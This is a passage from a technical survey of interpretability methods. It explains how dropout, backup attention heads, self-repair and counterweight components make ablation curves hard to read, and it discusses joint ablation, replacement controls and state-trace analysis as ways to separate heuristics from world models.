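Extra copies take up neurons that a network could use for something else, so training probably produces them only where they lower the training loss. They do so under dropout, a common training method. Even without copies, removing a component can hurt performance less than expected, because later components behave differently once it is missing. Both effects can occur whether the network relies on rules or on an internal state.

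### Training with random removals

At every training step, dropout randomly sets each neuron in a layer to zero with a fixed probability *p* and multiplies the remaining activations by 1/(1 − *p*) to keep the layer's average output the same. After training, the network uses all its neurons. If *p* is 0.3, the network has already trained under roughly the conditions a researcher creates at the 30% point of an ablation curve. The main difference is that researchers normally don't scale up the surviving neurons, so their combined signal falls to 70%.

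A short calculation shows why dropout favours redundancy. Suppose that a later layer computes a weighted sum of the activations,

*y* = the sum of *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ,

where *h*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and *w*ᵢ its weight. Under dropout, each term is zero with probability *p* and *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ/(1 − *p*) otherwise. Its average is still *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, but it now has a variance of (*w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ)² × *p*/(1 − *p*). The neurons drop out independently, so these variances add up. If training minimises the squared error of *y*, dropout therefore adds an average penalty of

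*p*/(1 − *p*) × the sum of (*w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ)².

When *p* is 0.5, the first factor is 1. If one neuron supplies a signal of 1, the penalty is 1. If ten identical neurons each supply 0.1, *y* is the same, but the penalty falls to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The formula is exact only for a linear readout and squared error, but dropout probably also favors spreading a signal across neurons in deeper networks with other losses.

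The penalty depends on the size of each neuron's contribution, not its meaning. Spreading *h*ᵢ over ten neurons lowers the penalty equally whether *h*ᵢ is the output of a rule such as "the answer lies between 150 and 180" or the colour of a square on an Othello board. A curve that stays flat at first may therefore reflect the training method more than what the network learned.

Dropout also rewards distributed patterns, though less than exact copies. In the superposed layer of 100 neurons described earlier, with four other features active, the squared contributions to a signal of 1 add up to 0.05 on average. A hundred identical neurons would give 0.01, and a single dedicated neuron would give 1. Interference between features accounts for the difference between 0.05 and 0.01.

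### Robustness up to the dropout rate

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, suspected that dropout would make networks robust only up to a point. They reasoned that a network could withstand dropout by copying each neuron's information to several others, but training would encourage only as many copies as the dropout rate required.

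Suppose that training produces just enough copies of each value to keep the chance of dropout removing them all at or below 1%. With a dropout rate of 0.1 this takes two copies, and with a rate of 0.3 it takes four. If a researcher later removes half the neurons at random, the network trained at 0.1 loses 25% of its values and the one trained at 0.3 loses 6%. If the researcher removes 70%, they lose 49% and 24%. The two curves would differ even if the networks had learned the same thing.

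Morcos and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that recognised handwritten digits, using dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They trained some on the true labels and others on random labels. Because a network can only memorise random labels, they measured accuracy on the training images as they set more and more neurons to zero.

Both kinds of network lost little accuracy until the fraction removed reached the dropout rate. Soon after that point, the networks trained on random labels began to lose accuracy. They were much more sensitive to further removals than the networks trained on true labels, which were about equally robust at all three dropout rates.

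A network that has memorised random labels has no situation to model, and what it has learned resembles a lookup table. Its curve was still flat up to the dropout rate, so a flat start is no evidence of a world model. The other networks stayed robust beyond that rate, and this must have another source because it didn't depend on the rate. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity than learning the structure in the data, so a random removal is more likely to hit something important in a network that memorises. That separates memorising from generalising, but a compact set of rules about pen strokes and a compact internal description of the digit would both count as generalising, and the curve doesn't show which of them a network has.

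Batch normalisation, another training method, had a larger effect on robustness. It rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread, calculated over a batch of training examples. Image classifiers with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust to ablation than classifiers of the same design without it. Their units were also less selective for single categories, although each carried more information about the categories overall.

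Across 192 image classifiers with different training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. The curve can therefore help a researcher judge how well a network generalises, but it doesn't show how the network does so.

Morcos and colleagues ablated by setting activations to zero because replacing them with their averages did more damage. Li and Janson found the opposite in GPT-2 small. Dropout is one reason to expect such differences, because it sets activations to zero throughout training and so prepares a network for zero ablation but not for mean ablation.

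### How dropout hides specialised units

Dropout can also change which inputs fail. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, then removed one unit at a time. A unit is a detector that the network applies across the whole image. Removing a fifth-layer unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

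They then trained another version with 50% dropout in the fifth layer. Removing any single unit from that layer now caused a much smaller loss in the category it affected most. Information about particular categories was spread across the layer, and far fewer units matched a recognisable visual concept. Overall accuracy was 2% lower. In the fourth layer, which had no dropout, single units became more important to particular categories.

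This weakens the test that separated networks A and B in the second section, where A's failures depended on which component was missing. Suppose that each of A's four rules occupied ten identical neurons, and that later layers needed only one of the ten. Removing any one neuron would then cause no failures, even though the network still consisted of four separate rules. Its failures would look specialised only if a researcher removed all ten neurons of one rule together. Zhou and colleagues' result for the fourth layer also suggests checking layers on both sides of a dropout layer before concluding that a network has no specialised parts.

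Both experiments are from 2018 and used small image classifiers. They show how dropout can shape an ablation curve, but not how large the effect is in current language models.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In self-repair, unlike with exact copies, later components change their outputs after an ablation, and the change restores part of the lost performance.

The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, which should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained this behavior with a circuit of 26 attention heads. It includes name-mover heads, which help write the correct name to the output, and backup name movers, which matter mainly when the primary ones are ablated.

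In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much backup heads hide the effect of removing primary heads. The intact model's logit margin for the correct name is 2.57, and removing the three primary name movers reduces it by only 0.28, or 11%. Removing the eight known backups as well caused 1.9 times the total damage from removing each head alone. Gong and colleagues find such backups by looking for heads whose removal matters more once the primary heads are gone.

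A network can learn to compensate for ablations without dropout, although dropout is an obvious possible cause because it trains a network to cope with missing parts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed this compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters that was trained without any form of dropout, including the variants that skip whole layers.

The method compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit when it passes straight to the final step. The total effect is how much that logit changes when a researcher ablates the layer and lets every later layer respond. On a set of factual prompts, such as which sport a named player plays, the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because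 ablation can also break later layers that depend on the missing one.

McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two kinds of response. In their examples, after they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than it had in the intact model, which they named the Hydra effect. Some later MLP blocks that had counteracted the answer also did so less.

These results don't show whether the later attention layer rebuilds the missing features or only raises the logit of the same answer by another route. McGrath and colleagues say that telling these apart would take more detailed experiments with several ablations. If the layer only raises the logit, a world model's internal state could be badly damaged while accuracy stays high, and an ablation curve would show only the accuracy.

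The result also doesn't show how much dropout adds when a network is trained with it. Measuring that would require two networks that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

### Repair by rescaling

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect on ordinary text, removing single attention heads instead of whole layers. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3.

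Each head of the language model Pythia-1B was resample-ablated on a million tokens, and heads in other models were ablated the same way on smaller samples. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model made up for part of the lost contribution on average. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model made up for almost nothing, and sometimes it made up for more than the head had contributed, so removing the head improved the prediction.

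Some heads in the last layer were repaired too, although the model has no attention or MLP block after that point to respond. The remaining cause is the final normalisation step, which divides the running total by a factor *S* proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the total, so the factor falls to a smaller value, *S′*, and the step magnifies what is left:

change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S′*) × change in direct effect.

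Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the drop, and the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30% of self-repair. Like the normalisation described earlier, it flattens logit-margin curves but should have little effect on accuracy. The effect also depends on the value that replaces the ablated output. On the tokens where one head in a smaller model mattered most, the scaling factor fell in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

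Rushing and Nanda attribute another part of the repair to small groups of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less when the head is ablated. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Counterweights and the dose of an ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components that seem to respond to an ablation were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model. On their account, their opposition disappears when the signal they oppose disappears, and no new mechanism switches on.

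A single ablation can't test this, because it gives only one measurement for each component. A backup that switches on and a counterweight that eases off would both leave the margin higher than expected. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the disturbance. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they found a core of one or two neurons accounting for 53–57% of the total effect on the answer.

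They measured each disturbance as a dose, λ, based on the core neuron's activation for both statements in a pair:

λ = (new activation − midpoint of the pair) / (half the difference between the statement's own activation and its partner's).

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. The usual replacement values then give the following doses.

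| New activation | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value (no change) | +1 | +1 |
| The midpoint, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Its partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

Setting this neuron to zero doesn't remove its signal, because zero is further towards "false" than the neuron's activation on the false statement. Zeroing therefore pushes the true statement past the false one and strengthens the correct verdict on the false statement. Mean ablation gives an average dose of zero if the test set is balanced, but pairs with a small activation difference receive large doses, up to 5.1 in size in these models. Resample ablation with statements from the same task has roughly equal odds of making almost no change or almost a full swap. Ablation curves that average over inputs therefore mix disturbances of very different strengths, even with a single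 replacement method.

Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict at each dose. They overwrote the component's activation with its value on the partner statement, in the same disturbed model, and recorded how far the margin fell. For doses between −1 and +1, the contribution was close to a straight line,

*E*(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the contribution at a dose of zero and γ is the slope. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, which works against the core's signal. One with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

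One of Mistral's neurons has an own value of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. By the fitted line, it lowers the correct verdict's margin by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 at a dose of zero and by almost nothing at a dose of −1. If a researcher removed the core's signal, this neuron would appear to restore 0.4 of the margin, although the way it responds to its input hadn't changed.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them on +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. Components whose input weights were better aligned with the core's output weights tended to have steeper slopes, which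 suggests that the coupling is a property of the trained network.

They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, swapping the signal in two name movers by varying amounts. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and they included five of the known backup name movers. The strongest by far was a head that earlier work had identified as suppressing whatever token the model is about to predict. On this account, the backups were already acting on the intact model's output, whereas Gong and colleagues describe the same group of heads as dormant until the primary heads fail.

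### Evidence for and against a standing opposition

The best evidence for counterweights, which doesn't depend on the straight line, is that many of these components lowered the correct verdict's margin even in the intact model. They did so in the base models too, so instruction training didn't create the opposition. Such components seem to be common. Ahmad and colleagues cite Oskin's comparison of 18 models, in which the output opposing the predicted token was typically seven times as large as the output supporting it.

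In an appendix, Ahmad and colleagues show that a curve with a quadratic term predicted the held-out doses better than a straight line, with about a sixth of the misfit. Their test therefore supports a smooth response, but not specifically a linear one. The measurements at each dose are also averages over 478 to 598 pairs of statements. If a component switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, its average response would still be smooth.

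In Llama, several components contributed almost nothing in the intact model but supported the verdict after the disturbance. The law can explain them if their own contribution and their opposition to the core cancel at a dose of +1, but that explanation depends on the fitted line. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that has no coupling in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

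Apart from GPT-2 small, the evidence also covers only one true-or-false task, read from a single token. The components all had output weights that favour or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold elsewhere. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three components that Ahmad and colleagues audited. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because swapping a signal replaces it with one of similar size, while deleting it tends to shrink the running total.

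### What counterweights do to the curve

How counterweights affect an ablation curve depends on whether the researcher also removes them. If a network's supporting components add 2 to the margin, and later counterweights subtract half of whatever support remains, the intact margin is 1.

If the researcher removes only supporting components, the margin falls in a straight line. With half of them gone, the support is 1, the counterweights subtract 0.5, and the margin is 0.5. Each removal lowers the margin by half of the component's direct effect. This counts as self-repair by Rushing and Nanda's definition, but the curve isn't flatter relative to its starting point.

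If the researcher removes components of both kinds at random, the curve bends. With half of each gone, the support is 1 and the remaining counterweights subtract only a quarter of it, so the margin is 0.75. When a fraction *f* of all components is missing, the average margin is

2(1 − *f*) × (1 − (1 − *f*)/2) = 1 − *f*².

| Components removed | Margin, only supporting components removed | Margin, both kinds removed |
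|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The last column also matches the average curve for a value stored in two exact copies when later layers need only one. A researcher could tell the two cases apart by removing only the suspected counterweights. Removing real counterweights would raise the margin from 1 towards 2, while removing one of two copies would leave it at 1. The test would not show whether the supporting components are independent rules that vote for an answer or neurons that carry one internal state, because the calculation uses only their total.

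## Joint removals, input-by-input damage and replacement controls

A researcher can learn more than an ablation curve shows by removing suspected counterweights on their own instead of removing components at random. They can also record the damage on each input separately, remove chosen components together, control what replaces the missing activations, or compare how much the same removals damage two tasks. Each method distinguishes some of the arrangements that produce the same curve. The damage from a removal is the amount by which it lowers the logit margin or, in some studies, the logit of the right answer.

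### Damage by input and component

To make a damage table, a researcher removes one component, records the damage on each input, and restores the component before removing the next. The table has a row for each input and a column for each component. If the components are specialised rules, each column should show damage only on the inputs its rule covers, as for network A in the four-component example. If they are interchangeable parts of one signal, the columns should look alike. Under superposition, the columns differ irregularly because a neuron's contribution depends on which other features are active.

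A network with a world model can also show damage confined to certain inputs, which looks like evidence of heuristics. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) report such a case in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on worked solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, each written as a sequence of placements such as "5 in row 1, column 1". In Sudoku, every digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in each row, column and three-by-three box. The model completed 97.5% of unseen grids correctly.

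One set of linear classifiers, trained on the network's activations, predicted whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box, which makes 243 yes-or-no questions. In the middle layers, these classifiers were always right. Classifiers for the digit in each individual cell never exceeded 80% accuracy. The network had organised its description of the grid around the constraints of the game. Later layers used this description, since overwriting parts of it changed the model's top prediction in about 99% of cases.

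The last MLP block contains 91 neurons that each respond when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and ten have two. When a neuron fires, it raises the logits of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount. The right digit already ranks first among the nine in 98.8% of cases, so the boost leads the network to fill that cell.

Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 boards on which two cells each had a single possible digit. They mean-ablated the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill. The logit of that placement fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the placement in the other cell rose by 0.66. This result alone might lead a researcher to conclude that the network was a list of 81 separate rules.

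The damage was local because the ablated neurons read the description of the grid but don't store it. Ablating components that help write the description can also cause local damage. Kniazev and Fijalkow mean-ablated three attention heads that each attend to one region, such as the last three rows. This raised the logits of illegal placements in the head's own region by 0.94 to 1.69 and slightly lowered those in a comparison region. A network can lose one part of a world model without losing the rest.

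The opposite result, diffuse damage, would also be hard to interpret. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their Sudoku network without dropout, and in Zhou and colleagues' image classifiers, dropout made the damage from removing single units much less specific. If trained with dropout, the Sudoku network might show diffuse damage while using the same detectors, each spread over several neurons.

### Removing two components together

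The pairwise interaction between components *i* and *j* is

*I*(*i*, *j*) = damage from removing both − damage from removing *i* − damage from removing *j*.

The following examples all start from an intact margin of 1.

| Arrangement | Damage, *i* removed | Damage, *j* removed | Damage, both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent votes | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two neurons in one linear distributed code | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
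| Two exact copies, either of which is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Two steps in a chain, both of which are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The test detects copies and chains, but it gives zero for both independent votes and a linear distributed code, so it can't distinguish the two arrangements closest to the original dispute.

The zero interactions also depend on measuring the margin before any rescaling. With the hundred independent heuristics at μ/σ = 0.5, removing either of two groups of 48 lowers accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points, but removing both leaves four heuristics and lowers it by 15.9. The interaction measured in accuracy is therefore strongly positive, although no heuristic is a copy of another. Normalisation can have a similar effect on the margin. If rescaling changes the remaining signal from *k*/*n* to √(*k*/*n*), removing a quarter of the neurons lowers the margin by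 0.134 of its full value and removing two quarters lowers it by 0.293, so the interaction is +0.025 for a single linear code.

### Opposite names for the same sign

Studies of joint ablation differ in what they mean by redundancy, so a reader comparing them has to check each definition. Gong and colleagues treated joint damage larger than the sum of the separate damages as the mark of a backup, while several other studies use "redundancy" for joint damage smaller than that sum.

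In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of individual cells. He removed related sparse autoencoder features, separately and together, and measured how much features in a later layer changed. The joint effect was typically 0.74 of the sum of the separate effects for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three. He calls a joint effect below the sum redundancy and one above it synergy. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) makes the same comparison for attention heads and influential neurons in medical language models. It warns that its one large effect is a single measurement that nobody has repeated.

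| Study | Components removed together | Joint effect divided by the sum of separate effects | The study's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Name movers and their backups | 1.9 | Backups took over |
| Kendiukhov | Pairs of related features | 0.74 | Redundancy |
| *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* | Heads and influential neurons, in one model | 0.76 | Redundancy |

The confusion probably comes from the difference between adding and removing components. Suppose a network contains two exact copies of a component. If a researcher starts with nothing and adds both, the first supplies the whole value and the second supplies none, so the joint gain is smaller than the sum of the gains from adding each alone. If the researcher starts with the intact network and removes both, the first removal does no damage and the second does all of it, so the joint damage is larger than the sum of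 the damage from removing each alone. A less-than-additive effect therefore indicates copies only when components are being added.

When joint removals do less damage than the sum of the separate removals, a chain is a better explanation than a pair of copies. A floor could also explain the result, since a second removal can't further silence a later feature that the first has already silenced. Interchangeable copies would produce more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. Kendiukhov found this pattern in only seven of the 5,000 effects he measured for groups of three, so his study of "massive redundancy" found almost no copies in this sense.

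Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, also read a negative interaction as redundancy. Their small transformer classifies jets, the sprays of particles that form in a collider, by whether a top quark produced them. They zeroed its most important attention heads individually and in all 15 pairs. Pairs in different layers were close to additive, with interactions between −0.44 and +0.02. Pairs in the same layer had interactions as low as −1.51, which Rai and Ganguly interpreted as one head compensating for another.

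The separate damages, calculated from the sums Rai and Ganguly report, cast doubt on this. In the table below, "L0H1" means head 1 in layer 0.

| Heads in the same layer | Damage, stronger head removed | Damage, weaker head removed | Damage, both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 and L0H2 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| L1H3 and L1H0 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| L1H3 and L1H1 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| L1H0 and L1H1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

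In all four pairs, removing both heads did the same damage as removing only the weaker one, to within 0.001. Real compensation is unlikely to produce that match four times, but the match would be expected if the code that switched off the second head in a layer also switched the first one back on. If so, the strongest "redundancies" in the study come from a programming error, not the network.

### What pairs leave out

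A pair's interaction also depends on which other components are present. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three binary inputs whose output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Replacing any one input with a random value makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the intact system, removing one input does the full damage and removing a second adds nothing, so every pair has a strongly negative interaction. If the third input is already missing, removing the other two does no further damage, so every pair has an interaction of zero.

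They propose three numbers for each component instead of one score per pair. They add the component to every possible set of the others and record its smallest gain, its gain when added alone, and its largest gain. The smallest gain is unique, the gain alone minus the smallest is redundant, and the largest minus the gain alone is synergistic. If two components are exact copies, each provides the full gain when added alone but no gain when the other is already present, so its whole value is redundant. In the odd-number example, each input provides no gain alone and the full gain once the other two are present, so its value is entirely synergistic.

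The method solves the problem of signs, but it requires measuring 2ⁿ sets for n components. Aghilar and colleagues could do this for ten heads of GPT-2 small, which takes 1,024 sets, but not for a whole network. The method also gives an independent vote and a neuron in a linear code the same profile, because each adds the same amount whatever else is present.

Pairwise removals can miss much of what happens in larger ones. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), mean-ablating a group of GPT-2 heads involved in continuing repeated sequences destroyed far more of that ability than ablating its parts separately did in total. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026), a method for choosing which heads a network can do without made smaller errors after it learned from joint removals as well as from pairs. The improvement was about 20% at the largest of three head budgets and borderline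 at the smallest, so pairs had captured most of the structure at that budget.

### Removing a group before testing a candidate

Conditional co-ablation avoids measuring every combination. Gong and colleagues choose a primary group *P*, such as the three name movers, and test each remaining component *u* in two states of the network:

score of *u* = size of the effect of removing *u* when *P* is already missing − size of the effect of removing *u* when *P* is intact.

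The method measures an effect by how much it changes the model's probabilities over all tokens, so it doesn't require the right answer. Each candidate takes two extra runs of the network.

The score is needed because measurements on the intact network can miss a backup. Suppose the margin equals the larger of two signals, a primary one of 2 and a backup of 1. Removing the backup or changing it slightly leaves the margin at 2. Suppose a third component also has an activation of 1 but connects to nothing. The backup and this irrelevant component have the same activation, the same effect when removed and the same sensitivity to small changes. Once the primary signal is removed, the margin is 1, and removing the backup lowers it to zero, while removing the irrelevant component still does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that such cases exist, so no score based only on these measurements of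 separate components in the intact network can always tell a dormant backup from a useless component.

They also prove that the change in a component's effect is the sum of all the interactions that link it to the primary group. If there are three primary heads, three interactions involve one of them, three involve two, and one involves all three. The method measures only the total of these seven interactions.

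Independent votes and a linear distributed code should score zero on the raw logits, because removing *P* doesn't change what another component contributes. Copies should score above zero. Gong and colleagues tested whether the method could identify the eight known backups in GPT-2 small among 141 candidate heads. They measured accuracy as the chance that a method ranks a random backup above a random other head, so guessing scores 0.5.

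| Method | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best score from the intact network | 0.665 |
| Best score from the network with the primary heads missing | 0.767 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation after removing 16 other groups of three heads | 0.40 on average |

For the control in the last row, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for ones that roughly matched the name movers in damage, change to the output and depth. Removing these groups didn't expose the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the network is disturbed. Rescaling of the total by the final normalisation wasn't the cause either, because preventing it raised the main result from 0.941 to 0.983.

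They then tested whether the eight highest-scoring heads carry out the repair. With the name movers missing, they held these heads at the outputs they had in the intact network, which stopped them from responding. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Holding eight random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread between trials.

The evidence is weaker beyond the known backups. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with measured repair in 12 further tests, covering four types of attention head but only two kinds of behaviour. The scores and the measured repair agreed in direction in 11 tests, but their average rank correlation was only about 0.12. A researcher also has to choose the primary group in advance.

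A high conditional co-ablation score doesn't show that a head was inactive in the intact network. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the margin by itself and subtracts 0.5 in response to the primary signal. Its net contribution is zero until the signal disappears, then 0.5, so it would rank highly. Ahmad and colleagues' standing counterweights can behave this way. The method also doesn't show what a backup restores, because a second head that detects the same rule and a second copy of an internal state would both become more important after the first is gone.

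### Replacing activations with those from other inputs

A replacement control is resample ablation in which the source input, called the donor, is chosen deliberately. The donor determines which information changes. If a rule neuron responds identically to both inputs, swapping its activation does nothing. If a group of neurons stores an internal state, a donor that puts the network in the same state should do no harm, however different the two inputs look. If a neuron has several exact copies, swapping the activation of just one should also do little, whatever the donor.

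Yavuz (2026) shows why such a control matters in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. He measured all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons he selected in small language models. This gives a complete table of the results that an ablation curve would average together.

His first study gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Zeroing the 12 neurons he had selected lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of all the subsets with an *R*² of 0.99, and no pair interacted noticeably. The same neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, he had found a group of neurons that independently support the right answer.

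When he gave the same neurons their activations from other capital questions, the margin didn't change. Their activations were about 2.5 in size and hardly varied between questions, typically differing from the average by 0.12. Zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on. The group carried no detectable information about any particular capital, so the additive table wasn't evidence of separate rules about capitals or of a distributed record of the question. Part of a smooth ablation curve made with zeros could come from removing signals like this.

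His second study used questions that require two facts. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. In most cases, the model's preferred answer flipped from the final answer to the intermediate one, here from Scar to Simba. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never caused this flip.

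| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer flipped | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons that flipped the Lion King answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping groups that were each sufficient | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| *R*² of the prediction from single neurons | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Fall in margin on the same question, relative to its original size | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
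| Fall in margin when the same neurons were patched in other questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

In the Lion King example, the effect grew smoothly with the number of neurons copied, even though the intervention pushed the model towards a particular intermediate answer. A smooth curve over subsets is therefore compatible with neurons that carry specific content as well as with neurons that carry a constant signal, as in the capital questions.

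A plain sum of neuron contributions can contain two non-overlapping groups that each flip the answer when removed, even if neither group is a copy of the other. This happens when the neurons' total contribution is large enough relative to the margin. Suppose that removing any one of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.25. If the intact margin is 1, removing any five neurons flips the answer, and there is room for two separate groups of five. If the intact margin is 2, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine out of 12 must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. When the intact margin was below 4, 13 of 15 flipped questions had non-overlapping sufficient groups, compared with four of 13 when it was 4 or higher. He chose the cutoff after seeing part of the data, so the true difference may be smaller.

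The neurons' effects are less specific than the flips suggest. Activations from a two-fact question on another subject also lowered the margin, typically by 85% to 92% of its original size. So the effect comes partly from disrupting the right answer and only partly from supplying "Simba". The selection method also favours neurons that matter individually. It would probably miss groups like the four critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found, which matter only together.

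Researchers could test the two hypotheses more directly in Othello-GPT by swapping the activations of a group of neurons between two games that reach the same board by different moves. The swap should have little effect on the model's predictions if the neurons represent the board, but should change them if the neurons implement rules about the order of moves. Swapping activations near the output, however, should have little effect under either hypothesis, because the legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is.

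### Rebuilding a component from its neighbours

The replacement value can also be computed from the same input. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, removed single units from image classifiers and estimated each missing activation from eight other units in the same layer. Where the removal did noticeable harm, the estimate helped in 84% of cases and typically recovered about 69% of the damage. How well the other units predicted the missing activation was a better guide to recovery than how much information the removed unit carried about the right answer.

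Exact copies should pass this test completely, and unrelated rules should fail it. The typical figure of 69% suggests that most of these units share information with their neighbours, as Doimo and colleagues found for the last layers of some image classifiers.

A state in superposition would usually fail this test, however. If a layer stores 400 independent, equally common features in random patterns, two neurons are almost uncorrelated, and eight randomly chosen neighbours would predict only about 2% of a neuron's variance (8/400). Each neuron carries a little of every feature, yet no small group of other neurons can replace it. Unrelated rules would fail too, so failure doesn't count against a distributed world model.

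### Plotting two tasks against each other

Two tasks with different ablation curves seem to depend on different mechanisms. Psychologists studying brain damage and memory also had to ask whether different patterns of impairment meant different mechanisms, and in 1979 the mathematical psychologist Donald Bamber proposed state-trace analysis as a way to check. A researcher tests both tasks under several kinds of damage and plots one point for each condition, with performance on one task along each axis and the number of components removed left off the plot.

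If performance on both tasks depends only on a single quantity and improves as that quantity grows, all the points lie on one rising curve. Suppose, in the superposed layer with four other active features, one task requires reading one square of the board correctly and another requires reading three, with independent errors.

| Neurons left | Accuracy on one square | Accuracy on three squares |
|---|---|---|
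| 25 | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| 9 | 93.3% | 81.3% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 59.6% |

With nine neurons left, accuracy has fallen by 7 points on the one-square task and 19 points on the three-square task. Accuracy on three squares is always the cube of accuracy on one, so this difference is not evidence of two mechanisms. Removing a different random set of neurons, or using another layer that stores the state in the same way, changes both accuracies but not the relationship between them.

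Removing more and more components at random is a poor test, because performance on both tasks usually falls throughout. Plotting one task's performance against the other's then always gives a rising curve, even if the tasks use entirely separate rules. The researcher should damage the model in at least two ways, such as by removing components from different layers, and check whether the results trace the same curve.

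In 1988, the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner described the pattern that a single quantity can't produce, which they called reversed association. Performance on two tasks improves together across some conditions, while across others it improves on one task and gets worse on the other. In an ablation experiment, the intact network usually supplies part of this pattern because it does well on both tasks. If removing group 1 hurts mainly task A and removing group 2 hurts mainly task B, then plotting task A scores against task B scores for the intact network and the two ablated ones gives three points that can't lie on one rising or falling curve.

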